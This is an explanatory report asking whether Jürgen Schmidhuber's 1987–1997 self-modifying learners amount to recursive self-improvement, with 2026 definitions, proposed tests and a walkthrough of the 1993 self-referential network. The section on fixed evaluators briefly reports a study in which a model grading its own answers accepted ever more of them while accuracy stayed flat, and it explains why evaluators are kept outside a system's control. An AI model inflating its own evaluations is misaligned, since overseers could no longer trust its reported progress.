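# Did the self-modifying learners of the 1990s demonstrate recursive self-improvement?

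## The self-modifying learners of 1987 to 1997

In recursive self-improvement, a system improves its own ability to improve itself. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good speculated informally that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design a better one and so set off an "intelligence explosion". Between 1987 and 1997 the German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber worked on a narrower, more concrete version of the idea, at first mostly alone and later with colleagues, at universities in Munich and Boulder and at IDSIA, a research institute in Lugano. He described programs and neural networks that could change the procedure by which they learned. Much later he began to call this work the first concrete recursive self-improvement. Whether that description fits depends on which parts of each system could change and on the results of any experiments with it.

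### Learning, transfer and learning to learn

A student who spends a year learning Spanish from grammar tables has learned a task. If she then learns Italian faster because many words and verb endings are similar, that is transfer. Her knowledge of Spanish helps, but she still studies the same way. While learning Italian, she keeps a log, notices that she learns more words from an hour of conversation than from an hour of tables, and drops the tables. She then starts Finnish, which shares almost no vocabulary with the other two. Her Spanish is of little use, but the new way of studying still helps, so she has learned to learn. If the log also helps her find further improvements to her study habits more quickly, her self-improvement has started to become recursive.

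Researchers also call learning to learn "meta-learning", but they differ on how broadly to define it. *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) reserved the term for learners that measure how early learning affects later learning and use those measurements to decide which strategies to keep. This definition excludes improvement by luck, such as that of a student whose Finnish improves because she lost her textbook and drifted into conversation practice.

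In his retrospective *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)*, Schmidhuber (2020) set a still stricter standard. He requires a learning algorithm written in a general-purpose programming language, with instructions that can rewrite the algorithm itself. In his view, a network that learns new pictures faster because it has trained on other pictures is only doing transfer learning, and a program that tunes a few numerical settings of its own search does not qualify either.

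The 1997 paper opens with a limit on what such learners can do. Almost all sequences of problems, in the mathematical sense of "almost all", have solutions with nothing in common, so experience with one problem doesn't help with the next. Even when two solutions share something, finding it may take longer than solving the second problem from scratch. Schmidhuber and colleagues therefore restricted their aims to task sequences "of a particularly friendly kind", which they thought were common enough in the real world. Their standard case is an easy task that prepares the learner for a harder, better-rewarded one.

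### The vocabulary

Much of the terminology comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program occasionally receives a number, the reward, that indicates how well it is doing, but gets no correct answers to copy. The later systems in this line of work try to increase the reward they collect per unit of time, counting the time they spend learning.

In most reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule that picks an action in a given situation. Schmidhuber, Zhao and Schraudolph (1997), in *Reinforcement learning with self-modifying policies*, used the word more broadly, for everything in a learner that can change, and defined a learning algorithm as whatever modifies the policy. Under these definitions, parts of the learning algorithm may be part of the policy, and then the policy's actions can alter how it will change in future. They called this a self-modifying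 policy.

The learner assembles its programs from primitives, the basic instructions that its designers supply. Some primitives are as simple as adding two numbers, but others give the learner considerable help. In one of the 1997 maze experiments, a single primitive made the simulated agent walk forward until something blocked its way and then turn left. The choice of primitives gives the learner its first inductive bias, meaning the preferences that make it try some solutions before others. Experience can shift that bias, and the 1997 paper treats every modification of the policy as such a shift.

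Training an ordinary neural network slowly adjusts its weights, the numbers attached to the connections between its units, and the weights then stay fixed while the network does its job. Fast weights change while the network is running and so can serve as a short-term memory. An outer learning rule is a fixed procedure that trains or filters the changeable part of a learner, and that the learner cannot change. The exam has this role for the language student, who can revise her study methods but not the exam itself.

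Schmidhuber regarded the fixed outer rule as necessary, writing in *A Neural Network That Embeds Its Own Meta-Levels* (1993) that there is "no way of making everything adaptive". Something has to favour algorithms that produce good results, and a learner free to alter that preference could satisfy it without learning anything. A fixed part therefore does not by itself disqualify a system, though designs differ in how much the fixed part does.

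### The 1987 thesis

The series begins with Schmidhuber's 62-page diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich, *Evolutionary Principles in Self-Referential Learning*, dated 14 May 1987. Schmidhuber (1987) argued that a learner should treat every problem as at least two problems, solving it and improving the strategies used to solve it, and that nobody should want to stop at the first level of such improvement. He offered two designs.

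The first design applied genetic programming to itself. Genetic programming scores a population of computer programs on a task, then makes new ones from the better scorers by altering them at random (mutation) or splicing two together (crossover). Schmidhuber had already used the method with two fellow students, Dickmanns and Winklhofer, to evolve programs for simple tasks, and he found the standard ways of producing variants trivial. His "meta-evolution" added a second pool of programs that modified the programs in the first. A third pool could modify the second, and so on with no set limit. The method of making new programs could therefore change at one level after another. The basis for scoring stayed fixed, since a program high in the hierarchy earned credit only through the performance of programs lower down. A hand-written procedure also had to produce the variants in whichever pool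 was highest at the time.

The second design tried to avoid the hierarchy of levels. Schmidhuber called it PSALM, for "prototypical self-referential associating learning mechanism". Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber, in *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds*, describe it as a kind of economy in which many small agents bid for the right to act, and winners may collect external reward when they reach a goal. Their possible actions include building new agents, connecting or modifying existing ones, and passing credit to others. The agents were meant to use these actions to learn credit assignment itself, which means working out which earlier steps contributed to a later success.

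John Holland's earlier "bucket brigade" had used similar auctions, in which each winner paid the agents whose earlier actions had enabled its own, but money could appear from nowhere and cause inflation. PSALMs held the total constant except for external reward and consumption. That conservation law was the fixed part, while the population of agents and the distribution of credit among them could change. Even with this law, Kwee and colleagues note, agents in one version could steal money from each other and spend it in ways that did nothing for the system as a whole.

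The thesis provides little evidence of recursive self-improvement, as its author acknowledged at the time. He implemented a simple self-extending language and reported a few results, but wrote in the abstract that they were not suited to showing concrete cases of self-reference. He judged the computers available to him clearly too weak to make such cases likely within a reasonable time. Seven years later he also criticized the design, saying that in 1987 he had offered no convincing way of assigning credit across the whole system.

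### The self-referential networks of 1992 and 1993

Schmidhuber next applied the idea to neural networks. In 1991 he had published a system in which one slowly changing network learned to set the fast weights of a second network. In a November 1992 technical report from the University of Colorado at Boulder, he combined the two into a single network. This network has extra inputs that receive its errors and the current values of its weights, and extra outputs that change those weights as it runs, including the weights that determine the changes.

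This network can therefore modify all of its own weights. The wiring, the measure of error and the outer learning rule stay fixed. That rule is gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting each weight in the direction that reduces the error, and here it adjusts only the network's initial weights. In principle, it could find initial weights that encode a better learning algorithm than gradient descent itself.

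Three conference papers followed in 1993, and none reports an experiment. In *A 'Self-Referential' Weight Matrix*, Schmidhuber called the construction a "thought experiment" and said his purpose was to show that such algorithms are possible at all. In *An 'Introspective' Network That Can Learn to Run Its Own Weight Change*, he left experimental evaluation for the future. He also expected trouble in practice because the error has an unusually large number of local minima, points where gradient descent gets stuck although better solutions exist elsewhere.

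### Incremental self-improvement, 1994

That outer rule, gradient descent, needs training sequences that can repeat exactly, so it cannot take a learner's whole history into account. Schmidhuber therefore replaced it in *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies* (1994, revised 1995) with a scheme he called incremental self-improvement. In this scheme the learner has a single life, so time is never reset between attempts and each change to the learner happens only once.

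The learner is a set of probabilities over primitives. At each step it draws an instruction at random according to the current probabilities and executes it. Schmidhuber supplied seventeen general-purpose primitives, plus a few for each task. Thirteen of the seventeen do ordinary computing, such as arithmetic, copying and jumping to another place in a program. The other four concern the learner itself. One reads a probability, one raises it, one lowers it, and one marks the end of a bout of self-modification. All instructions start out equally likely, so early behaviour is close to random. Some of the instructions drawn happen to change the probabilities, which also changes the chances of later modifications. The instructions that change the learner are drawn from the same probabilities as those that do the task, so there is no separate layer for meta-learning.

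Much was still outside the learner's control. The primitives were given, and a minimum probability kept every instruction available. The learner also could not change what Schmidhuber called an "unmodifiable top-level credit assignment strategy", which saved the old probabilities before each change and restored them if reward did not then come in faster than before. Unlike the 1993 papers, the 1994 report includes computer runs of two small tasks, which Schmidhuber described as illustrations "not designed to impress".

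In September 1994, two months before the report's first version, he had tried something simpler using Levin search, which tests programs in an order set by their probability and running time. Whenever the search solved a problem, he raised the probabilities of the instructions in the successful program and moved on to the next problem. At first glance, the results looked better than those of the self-modifying learner. He dropped the method because he had no principled way to decide how the probabilities should change, and he wrote that this objection led him to incremental self-improvement.

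### The success-story papers, 1996 and 1997

Schmidhuber returned to both approaches in papers he wrote at IDSIA with Jieyu Zhao, Marco Wiering and Nicol Schraudolph. They added a more general form of the 1994 undoing procedure, which they first called environment-independent reinforcement acceleration and later the success-story algorithm (SSA). SSA reverses policy changes that have not been followed by a lasting rise in reward per unit of time. Those changes can come from almost any source, so a designer can combine SSA with nearly any learning method.

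The longer of the two 1997 papers combines SSA with two very different learning methods. One is adaptive Levin search, essentially the method Schmidhuber had put aside in 1994, now with SSA to undo its mistakes. Experience changes the probabilities of instructions, and with them the learner's bias, but the formula for changing them is hand-written and the learner cannot modify it.

The other is incremental self-improvement, which has fewer instructions than it did in 1994. Only one instruction can alter the policy, and it does so by raising a chosen probability by 15 percent. When that instruction is used, and on which probability, depends on the policy itself. The timing of SSA's checks also depends partly on the policy, because the learner can postpone an evaluation until more reward has arrived. The 15 percent step, the minimum probability and SSA's test for keeping a change are fixed.

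Only the second learner could change how it learned. This difference is easy to miss because both learners appear in one paper, under one algorithm, with "self-improvement" in the title. A good result from the first learner is evidence that SSA works as a safeguard on a fixed learning rule, but it has little bearing on whether a system improved its own ability to improve.

### From "incremental" to "recursive"

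The papers of the period mostly used the phrases "incremental self-improvement", "metalearning" and "learning to learn". "Recursive self-improvement" became prominent later. Schmidhuber used it as the subtitle of his January 2017 slides, *Learning how to Learn Learning Algorithms*, where he contrasted his work with Good's informal remarks and listed his own "concrete algorithms" for it under the years 1987, 1993, 1994 and 2003. The last is the Gödel machine, a program designed to rewrite itself once it has proved the rewrite useful. He also called his diploma thesis the "first concrete design of recursively self-improving AI" in the slides. The 2020 overview uses the term too.

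The new label has some basis in the old texts. The stated aim of the 1994 report was to build a system that improves the way it learns, and also the way it improves the way it learns. In 1997 Schmidhuber and colleagues wrote that SSA favours self-modifications that lead to better self-modifications later, "recursively".

But the list of years groups very unequal work. The 1987 entry is a thesis whose author said its results could not show self-reference. The 1993 entry is a network described in papers that report no tests of it, and the 1994 entry is a program that ran for a billion steps on small problems. "Self-modifying" describes a mechanism, which anyone can confirm by reading the design. "Self-improvement" is a claim about the outcome, and "recursive" adds that the process of improving also improved. A learner could rewrite its own learning instructions for a billion steps and be no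 better at rewriting them by the end. Only measurements can rule that out, and for most of these systems the 1987–1997 papers report few or none.

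## What would count as genuine recursive self-improvement

In 1965, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a still better one. This argument doesn't require a program that edits its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of civilizational risk, treats Good's idea as a feedback process in technology, which could run through a whole research organization of people, programs and computers. The process is recursive because the gains from each round add to the capacity for the next.

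Good also set a very high threshold, and no learner of the 1990s comes close to it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, kept the loop without this threshold. Weng (2026), in *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement*, summarizes Yudkowsky's 2008 version, in which an AI uses its existing intelligence to improve the mechanisms that produce it. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) finds the same idea in his writings of 2001 and 2007, where self-improvement had to expand the capacity to improve and not only performance on tasks. A chess program that gets stronger by playing itself overnight has improved its chess, but Yudkowsky's loop starts only if the program also gets better at finding ways to become stronger.

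### Schmidhuber's standards of 1997 and 2020

In a note at the back of their 1997 paper on shifting inductive bias, Schmidhuber and colleagues defined "metalearning" and "learning to learn". Their definition concerns those terms, not recursive self-improvement, but it is the standard they set for themselves at the time. It requires a learner to measure how early learning affects later learning and to have an explicit method for turning those measurements into strategies. They also wanted the learner to be able to compare learning methods.

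The note therefore requires the learner itself to measure whether its changes help. This is a demanding design requirement, but it produces weak evidence, because a learner with a single life can compare its reward before and after a change but cannot find out what would have happened without it. If the tasks became easier at the same time, the change would look good even if it did not help. An experimenter can settle the matter with a control run that is identical except that the learner may not make the change.

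A second note distinguishes the work from Douglas Lenat's earlier system for discovering concepts, which occasionally needed people to step in and define which concepts were interesting. So in 1997 researchers already considered the amount of human help when they compared such systems.

Schmidhuber's 2020 definition concerns the structure of the system. It requires a self-rewriting algorithm in a universal programming language, one that can express any computation, and a surrounding framework that lets only useful modifications survive, "to allow for" recursive self-improvement. A system could therefore meet the definition without recursive self-improvement ever happening.

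Schmidhuber's exclusion of programs that only tune settings, such as the mutation rates of an evolutionary search, is also harder to apply than it looks. In 1997 he and his colleagues plotted how often one of their learners modified itself, and wrote that the curve was reminiscent of Hans-Paul Schwefel's 1974 work on self-adjusting mutation rates. They considered the main novelty to be how the learner concentrated its modifications on promising parts of the policy. A learner that can rewrite its whole learning algorithm may in practice do little more than turn a rate up and down, so we can't tell from its instruction set alone whether it did more than tune a setting.

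### The term in 2026

By 2026 the phrase "recursive self-improvement" had moved from writing about AI risk into company announcements, where its meaning varied from month to month. In May, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, saw signs of AI helping to speed up AI research, and called that process "recursive self-improvement". In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* used the phrase much more strictly, for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. By that standard, the company wrote, "We are not there yet", although Claude by then wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged.

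OpenAI used the looser sense that same month when it announced "early signs of recursive self-improvement", which it described as AI development "itself accelerated by AI" (quoted by gentic.news). In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described progress toward RSI and reserved "full RSI" for something the company did not yet know how to reach safely. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, judged the results and decided which systems to deploy. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) noticed that the article never spelled out the acronym and suggested that RSI was OpenAI's "new AGI", a reference to artificial general intelligence, the industry's earlier name for its goal.

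Acceleration alone is a poor criterion, since bigger computers also accelerate AI research and are not considered self-improving. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) adds the missing condition, a feedback loop in which AI helps with AI research, the research produces better AI, and the better AI helps even more. The "self" in this definition refers only to the process as a whole. *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* goes further and rejects the single self-improving system as an outdated idea from before modern AI. It attributes the gains to many partial automations across a research process that still includes people.

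The International Conference on Learning Representations, a large machine learning conference, held a workshop on recursive self-improvement in Rio de Janeiro in April 2026. The workshop's abstract covers a broad range of systems, including language models that rewrite their own prompts or code and robots whose controllers adapt to incoming data. It also adds a condition, an interest in "loops that actually get better — and can show it". Schmidhuber sat on the committee, and his 2020 page on metalearning is the first reference listed on the workshop's website.

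Journalists mostly used a strong definition close to Anthropic's. Fortune (2026) described models that design and build the next generation "with little human intervention". Under such a definition, current systems fail to qualify mainly because of the work humans still do. For *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, an article in the German magazine *Der Spiegel*, Schlak (2026) interviewed Zitong Yang, who had just completed a doctorate on self-improving AI at Stanford. Yang said current systems fell short of genuine recursive self-improvement because people still decided which part of the code the AI should improve and still had to check the results, since the AI was not good enough at judging its own work. The computer scientist Jeff Clune, whose company is trying to build such a system, told the magazine he saw about a 10 percent chance of self-improving AI within two years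 and a 50 percent chance within five. *RSI Is the New AGI* reported that many observers similarly distinguished agents that carry out engineers' requests from agents that run the whole effort, and that some suspected a good deal of marketing.

Technical surveys from the second half of 2026 focus less on whether humans are involved and more on what changes. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) requires that a modification the system keeps also change how it produces the next improvement. A program that updates its memory a thousand times under one fixed rule doesn't count. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) sets a looser standard. The system must take part in modifying itself, keep the modifications and use the revised version from then on, but it need not become any better. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), which maps 1,250 papers, found the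 vocabulary of self-improvement applied to everything from a model revising one answer to systems that conduct AI research by themselves.

### Four tests

These definitions mix together several things that a reader can check separately with the four tests below. The tests are this report's own, and no author discussed here uses them in this form.

A learner passes the access test if it can change how it learns, and the use test if it did so during a run. It passes the benefit test if its later learning sped up because of the change. It passes the compounding test if being a better learner then led it to find further improvements to its learning.

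Design documents can establish access, and a log of the run can establish use. Benefit is harder to establish because it is a causal claim. Weng describes the Self-Taught Optimizer of Zelikman and colleagues (2023), which starts with a short "improver" program that asks a language model to improve solutions to given problems. The improver is then given its own code to improve, and its score is the average quality of the solutions it produces across a set of tasks. With GPT-4 as the language model, rewriting itself over several rounds raised that average. With two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, the average fell, so there was no benefit even though access and use were the same.

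*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) is the closest published parallel to the tests. It separates five claims made in papers on recursive self-improvement: that the final system is better, that its gains accumulate over rounds, that the gains recur when someone reruns the whole process, that the improver itself got better, and that the improver's gains grow. A fixed improver can make the first three true. For the fourth, the paper calls for a swap test, in which an earlier and a later version of the improver each work on the same starting system with the same budget, and the experimenter compares the results. A control run over a whole lifetime is somewhat weaker evidence, because the system changes along with its improver and the two effects are hard to separate.

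Few recent papers reach this standard. Chen and colleagues found that, of the 26 studies that claimed a better improver, 23 reported some related comparison, but only four started the earlier and later improver from the same point with the same budget. It would therefore be unfair to fault only the experiments of the 1990s for lacking this comparison, though it would be a mistake to assume they would have passed it.

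Chen and colleagues' fifth claim is stricter than the compounding test. It requires repeated swap tests in which the improver's advantage keeps growing. The compounding test requires only that one improvement to learning led to another, which is the least that "recursive" can mean.

### A program that tunes its own step size

A hypothetical program searches for the lowest point of a valley. It can measure only the slope at its current position, so it moves downhill and stops when the slope has fallen to a hundredth of its starting value. The valley is a bowl in which the slope is proportional to the remaining distance to the bottom. Each step covers a tenth of that distance if the step size is 0.1, and half of it if the step size is 0.5.

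The program starts with a step size of 0.1. It raises the step size by 10 percent after every step that takes the program lower, and halves the step size after every step that takes the program higher. It reaches the bottom of the first valley after 17 steps, when the step size has grown to about 0.5.

The step size is part of how the program learns, and the program can change it, so it passes the access test, though narrowly. It cannot touch the 10 percent, the halving or the rule for stopping. The log confirms use. For benefit, the designer puts two copies at the top of a second valley of the same shape and switches the tuning off in both. The copy with the original step size needs 44 steps and the copy with the tuned one needs 7. Since nothing else differs, the tuning caused the speed-up. (Had the designer simply noticed that the second valley went faster than the first, the second valley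 might just have been easier.)

The program's improvements don't compound. A step size of 0.5 gets it down the slope sooner but doesn't help it find an even better step size, since it still adjusts the step size only by raising it 10 percent or halving it. The gains are also limited, because steps that are too large overshoot the bottom.

Suppose the program can also change the 10 percent, and it settles on 50. In a later valley where the step size has to be five times larger than the current one, it gets there in four increases instead of 17. An improvement to its learning has made the next improvement quicker to find, so this version passes the compounding test for one link in a chain of improvements. Something still has to decide when to change the 10 percent. If that is another fixed rule, the chain ends there, much as Schmidhuber's 1987 hierarchy of program pools ended at a hand-written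 procedure at the top.

The original program counts as recursive self-improvement under the generous definition in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, because it helps to modify itself, keeps the change and continues with the revised version. Schmidhuber's 2020 definition excludes it because tuning a setting doesn't count. The 1997 note also excludes it, because the program checks only whether the last step went downhill and never measures how an earlier change affected later learning.

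### Which definitions need which tests

In the table, "implied" means that the definition makes little sense without the test although it does not spell the test out.

| Definition | Access | Use | Benefit | Compounding | Further demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | through the design of successors | yes | yes | yes | ability far beyond any human's |
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | yes | yes | yes | yes | none |
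| Schmidhuber and colleagues, 1997, for learning to learn | yes, though choosing among strategies is enough | yes | yes | no | the learner measures the benefit itself |
| Schmidhuber, 2020 | yes, to the whole learning algorithm | implied | implied | no | universal language and a filter for useful changes |
| *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* | yes | yes | no | no | the system keeps its changes |
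| *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* | yes | yes | implied | no | the change affects how the next improvement comes about |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | yes, to the whole of AI development | yes | implied | implied | no human involvement |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | no | no | yes, for the company's research | no | none |

Much of the disagreement over the 1990s work arises because people apply different criteria. If only access and use are required, the designs and logs are enough to settle the question. Anyone who follows Yudkowsky also needs experimental evidence that the improvements compounded. Anthropic's definition excludes the 1990s learners regardless of the experimental results, because none of them built a successor from scratch.

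### Does a fixed evaluator disqualify a system?

All the self-modifying learners of the 1990s had some part they could not change. In the later ones, that part was the procedure that decided which changes to keep. Most of the definitions allow a fixed part. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026), for example, defines recursive development as changing the procedures that generate, evaluate or admit future updates. A system that changes only how it generates them would qualify.

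There is also a practical reason to keep the evaluator outside the system's control. Chen and colleagues describe a study in which a model judged its own answers and accepted more and more of them, while their accuracy on a hidden test stayed the same. Weng wants permission controls to sit outside the loop for similar reasons. A fixed evaluator can also fail. In a robotics study that Chen and colleagues cite, changes to the robot's skills kept passing their tests, but the robot never completed the task.

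Schmidhuber's later design, the Gödel machine of 2003, goes furthest toward a changeable evaluator. It may rewrite any part of its code, including the part that searches for proofs, but it must first prove that the rewrite is useful. At the start, "useful" means whatever the designers wrote into its axioms.

Yang's objection that people had to inspect the AI's work does not apply in the same way to the learners of the 1990s, because they got their reward from a formula and nobody reviewed their modifications one by one. His other objection, that people choose what the AI should improve, fits them rather well, since the researchers picked both the tasks and the primitives.

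A system can count as recursively self-improving if its measure of success is fixed, but not if its method of producing changes is fixed, because a learner that cannot alter that method fails the access test. The success-story algorithm blurs this distinction because it both measures success and undoes changes, and undoing bad changes is itself a way of improving. A learner that changed its policy at random could get better if a good enough filter removed the failures, without learning anything about how to learn. To rule this out, an experimenter would keep the filter and replace the learner's own choice of modifications with random ones made at the same rate. If the self-modifying learner did no better than that, its improvement would be due to the filter.

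## Theory: neural networks that can rewrite all their own weights

The self-referential network of 1992 and 1993 can change all of its weights while it runs, including the weights that determine which ones it changes next. Schmidhuber's earlier two-network design could not do this, because the first network could set the second one's weights but not its own. A third network that adjusted the first would have had the same limitation one level up, as did the extra pools of programs in the 1987 thesis. *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself* (Irie, Schlag and colleagues, 2022) describes the self-referential design as a way to collapse all these levels into a single weight matrix, the table that holds all of a network's weights.

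Schmidhuber presented the design at 1993 conferences in Amsterdam (*A 'Self-Referential' Weight Matrix*), San Francisco (*A Neural Network That Embeds Its Own Meta-Levels*) and Brighton (*An 'Introspective' Network That Can Learn to Run Its Own Weight Change Algorithm*). The three papers describe essentially the same network.

### How the network reads and changes a weight

The network is recurrent, which means the activations of its units (the numbers they currently hold) affect their activations at the next time step. Every unit except the inputs receives a connection from every unit, including itself. It multiplies each incoming activation by the connection's weight, adds the results and passes the sum through a fixed function.

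Such a network always has more connections than units, so it cannot have a separate output to control each weight. Any output added for that purpose would bring new connections, which would need outputs of their own. Schmidhuber therefore gave each connection a binary address, like a location in computer memory. The number of address bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of connections, rounded up, so a few units can select any weight in the network.

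Besides its ordinary inputs and outputs, the network has several special units. The analysing units select a connection, and an input called val receives its weight one step later. The modifying units select a connection to change, and an output called Δ (delta) gives the size of the change, positive or negative. The eval inputs receive the network's errors. For each ordinary output, the error is the correct value minus the actual value at the previous step, or zero if the task specifies no correct value for that step.

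The equation for reading a weight is:

val(t+1) = Σₖ g(‖ana(t) − adrₖ‖²) · wₖ(t)

Here t is the time step, wₖ(t) is the weight of connection k at that time, and Σₖ is the sum over all connections. The address of connection k, a fixed string of zeros and ones, is adrₖ, and ana(t) is the list of activations of the analysing units. The squared distance between the two, ‖ana(t) − adrₖ‖², is the sum of the squared differences between their corresponding entries. The function g turns this distance into a number between 0 and 1. If g is 1 at distance zero and close to 0 everywhere else, only the weight at the address given by ana(t) contributes noticeably to the sum.

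The equation for changing a weight uses the same device:

wₖ(t+1) = wₖ(t) + Δ(t) · g(‖adrₖ − mod(t)‖²)

Here mod(t) is the list of activations of the modifying units. Every connection gets a share of Δ at every step, but the share is negligible for all except the chosen one.

With a narrow g, the network can read only one weight and change only one per time step. Schmidhuber therefore held each input pattern constant for several steps to give the network time to inspect and alter itself before the next pattern arrived. He also noted that a designer could easily let it change several weights at once.

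### A read and a write with 12 connections

The 12 connections, numbered 0 to 11, need four-bit addresses because three bits give only eight. Connection 6 has the address 0110, and connection 9 has 1001. Schmidhuber left the exact form of g open, and this example uses e^(−10s), where s is the squared distance. This equals 1 when s is 0 and about 0.00005 when s is 1, the smallest squared distance between two different addresses.

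Suppose connection 6 has a weight of 0.5 and the analysing units have the activations 0, 1, 1, 0. These match the connection's address, 0110, exactly, so its weight counts in full. Connection 7, at 0111, differs in one bit and adds only 0.00005 times its own weight. One step later, val is almost exactly 0.5.

To change the weight of connection 9, the modifying units take the activations 1, 0, 0, 1. If the weight was −0.2 and Δ is 0.3, the new weight is 0.1, and the other weights barely change. If connection 9 leads into one of the modifying units, this change also affects which weights the network will change later, and so alters how the network learns.

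Unit activations are often not exactly 0 or 1. With activations of 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the squared distance from 0110 is 0.04 and g is 0.67, so val is about 0.34 instead of 0.5.

Twelve connections are enough to show how the addressing works but too few for a complete network. By Schmidhuber's formulas, a network with one ordinary input and one ordinary output needs at least three input units and twenty other units, including nine analysing units and nine modifying units. That makes 23 × 20 = 460 connections, which is within the 512 that nine-bit addresses can distinguish.

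### The outer learning rule

The network starts with random weights, so at first it reads and changes itself haphazardly. Gradient descent then looks for initial weights from which it does something useful. It works on the total error E, which is half the sum of the squared eval values over all ordinary outputs and all time steps. After each training sequence, it adjusts every initial weight:

wₖ(1) ← wₖ(1) − η · ∂E/∂wₖ(1)

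The derivative ∂E/∂wₖ(1) is the rate at which the total error changes with the initial weight of connection k. The learning rate η is a positive constant that scales the adjustment.

This error measure rewards fast learning without a separate score for speed. A training sequence can consist of many tasks joined end to end. If it contains twenty tasks of fifty steps each, a network that masters each task after ten steps will usually accumulate less error than one that needs forty. Gradient descent can therefore favour initial weights that make the network learn quickly.

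The derivatives are laborious to calculate because the weights change during the sequence. For every pair of connections, the algorithm tracks how much the current weight of one would differ if the initial weight of the other had been slightly higher. A different initial weight could have altered the size of a later change, or led the modifying units to change another connection instead. The algorithm updates each of these numbers at every time step to account for both effects.

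### Costs and local minima

For n connections there are n² pairs, so storage grows as n². Updating the number for one pair involves a sum over all the address bits, so the time per step grows as n² log n. Neither depends on the length of the sequence. The introductions to the Amsterdam and Brighton papers give the time as n log n. That appears to be a slip, since the derivations in both papers lead to n² log n and the algorithm has to update n² numbers at each step.

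For the smallest complete network, with 460 connections, this means 211,600 stored numbers and roughly two million multiplications per time step. A 1993 workstation could have handled that, though slowly. A network with 10,000 connections would have needed 100 million stored numbers. These requirements ruled out large networks, but they don't explain why there wasn't even a small trial.

Schmidhuber expected many local minima, which he attributed to the complicated way the network's activations develop over time. The addressing scheme probably makes this problem worse. Suppose that, in the example above, the network changed connection 9, but changing connection 8, at address 1000, would have reduced the error. With a narrow g, moving the last modifying unit slightly away from 1 sends almost none of the change to connection 8, so the gradient barely reflects that connection 8 would have been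 the better choice. A wider g would strengthen this signal, but each write would then also change neighbouring connections.

In the San Francisco and Brighton papers, Schmidhuber pointed to a variant that has fewer local minima and takes less computation to train. It seems to be the network in Schmidhuber (1993), *Reducing the ratio between learning complexity and number of time-varying variables*, which appeared in the same Amsterdam proceedings. Networks of this kind change many weights in a single operation instead of addressing them one at a time.

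### A thought experiment without a training run

The Amsterdam paper, presented as a "thought experiment", defines the network and derives the learning algorithm, but includes no task, trained network or results. The San Francisco and Brighton papers have no results either. In the San Francisco paper, Schmidhuber wrote that such systems "must still learn to use this mechanism" and that experiments were needed to find out how practical the approach was.

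The Amsterdam paper defines no task, though some later descriptions suggest otherwise. cybertronai's *self-referential-weight-matrix*, a project page about a 2026 rerun, credits the paper with a "small toy sequence-learning experiment" and calls the paper's definition of the task sketchy. According to the page, its makers could retrieve only part of the original and used a 2015 survey by Schmidhuber as their main description of it, which may explain the mistake.

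*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which Schmidhuber co-authored, is more ambiguous. It says that a line of research "successfully demonstrated" networks that program other networks, and then advanced to systems capable of modifying themselves. For the second step it cites both the 1993 design and the 2022 version by Irie and colleagues. Only the 2022 version had experiments, but a reader could easily conclude that both did.

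*Dataflow matrix machines as programmable, dynamically expandable, self-referential generalized recurrent neural networks* (2016), a paper from outside the group, correctly calls the 1993 work a thought experiment and credits a different work with the first recurrent network to learn a learning algorithm that worked well.

### Would training find a good learning rule?

The San Francisco paper argues that the network could in principle run any rule for changing its weights. A conventional computer with limited memory works by repeatedly applying simple logical operations, and a recurrent network with enough units and suitable weights can imitate those operations. Given enough time steps for each input, the network can therefore carry out any calculation that the computer would finish in a fixed number of cycles, including one that works out weight changes from the weights and errors. The modifying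 units and Δ then make those changes.

This argument establishes access in theory, within the limits of the network's size and the time available. If a good learning rule exists and fits into the network, some setting of the weights encodes it, but the argument doesn't provide a way to find that setting. Without a training run, there is no evidence of use, benefit or compounding.

The computing power in this argument comes from the recurrent connections rather than the special units, because Schmidhuber's imitation of a computer relies on weights that stay constant. In *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning*, Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022) showed that an ordinary recurrent network with enough memory can do everything a self-referential one can. It keeps a copy of the other network's weights in its activations and calculates each change to them, while its own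 weights stay fixed. They concluded that self-reference does not widen the range of things a network can represent as long as a human-designed method, such as gradient descent, sets the starting values. Self-reference could still make a good learning rule easier or harder to find, which would have to be tested by experiment.

Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell (2001), in *Meta-Learning with Backpropagation*, provide the closest early evidence on that question. They used gradient descent to train recurrent networks on examples from many different functions, one function after another, with the previous correct answer as an extra input. One set consisted of the sixteen logical functions of two inputs, such as AND and XOR. After training, a network could learn any of these from about ten examples while its weights stayed fixed, because the learning took place in its activations. They noted that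 their networks, unlike the 1993 network, did not require special units for reading and changing weights.

So gradient descent can find a working learning algorithm, at least for small families of functions. It is harder to say whether gradient descent could have found one in the 1993 network. Of the recurrent networks that Younger and colleagues tried, only long short-term memory (LSTM), which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published in 1997, fully succeeded. Younger and colleagues attributed its success to memory cells that hold a value unchanged for a long time and to gates that control what enters the cells.

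The self-referential network dates from 1993, but it has something similar to both features, so the failure of the other types may not count against it. Its weights keep their values until the modifying units point to them, and the addressing works as a kind of gate. But the network first has to learn to use the addresses. Ren and colleagues see this as a general difficulty, since early self-modifying systems had to search enormous spaces of low-level code or raw weights for a useful change.

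### Gradient descent stays fixed

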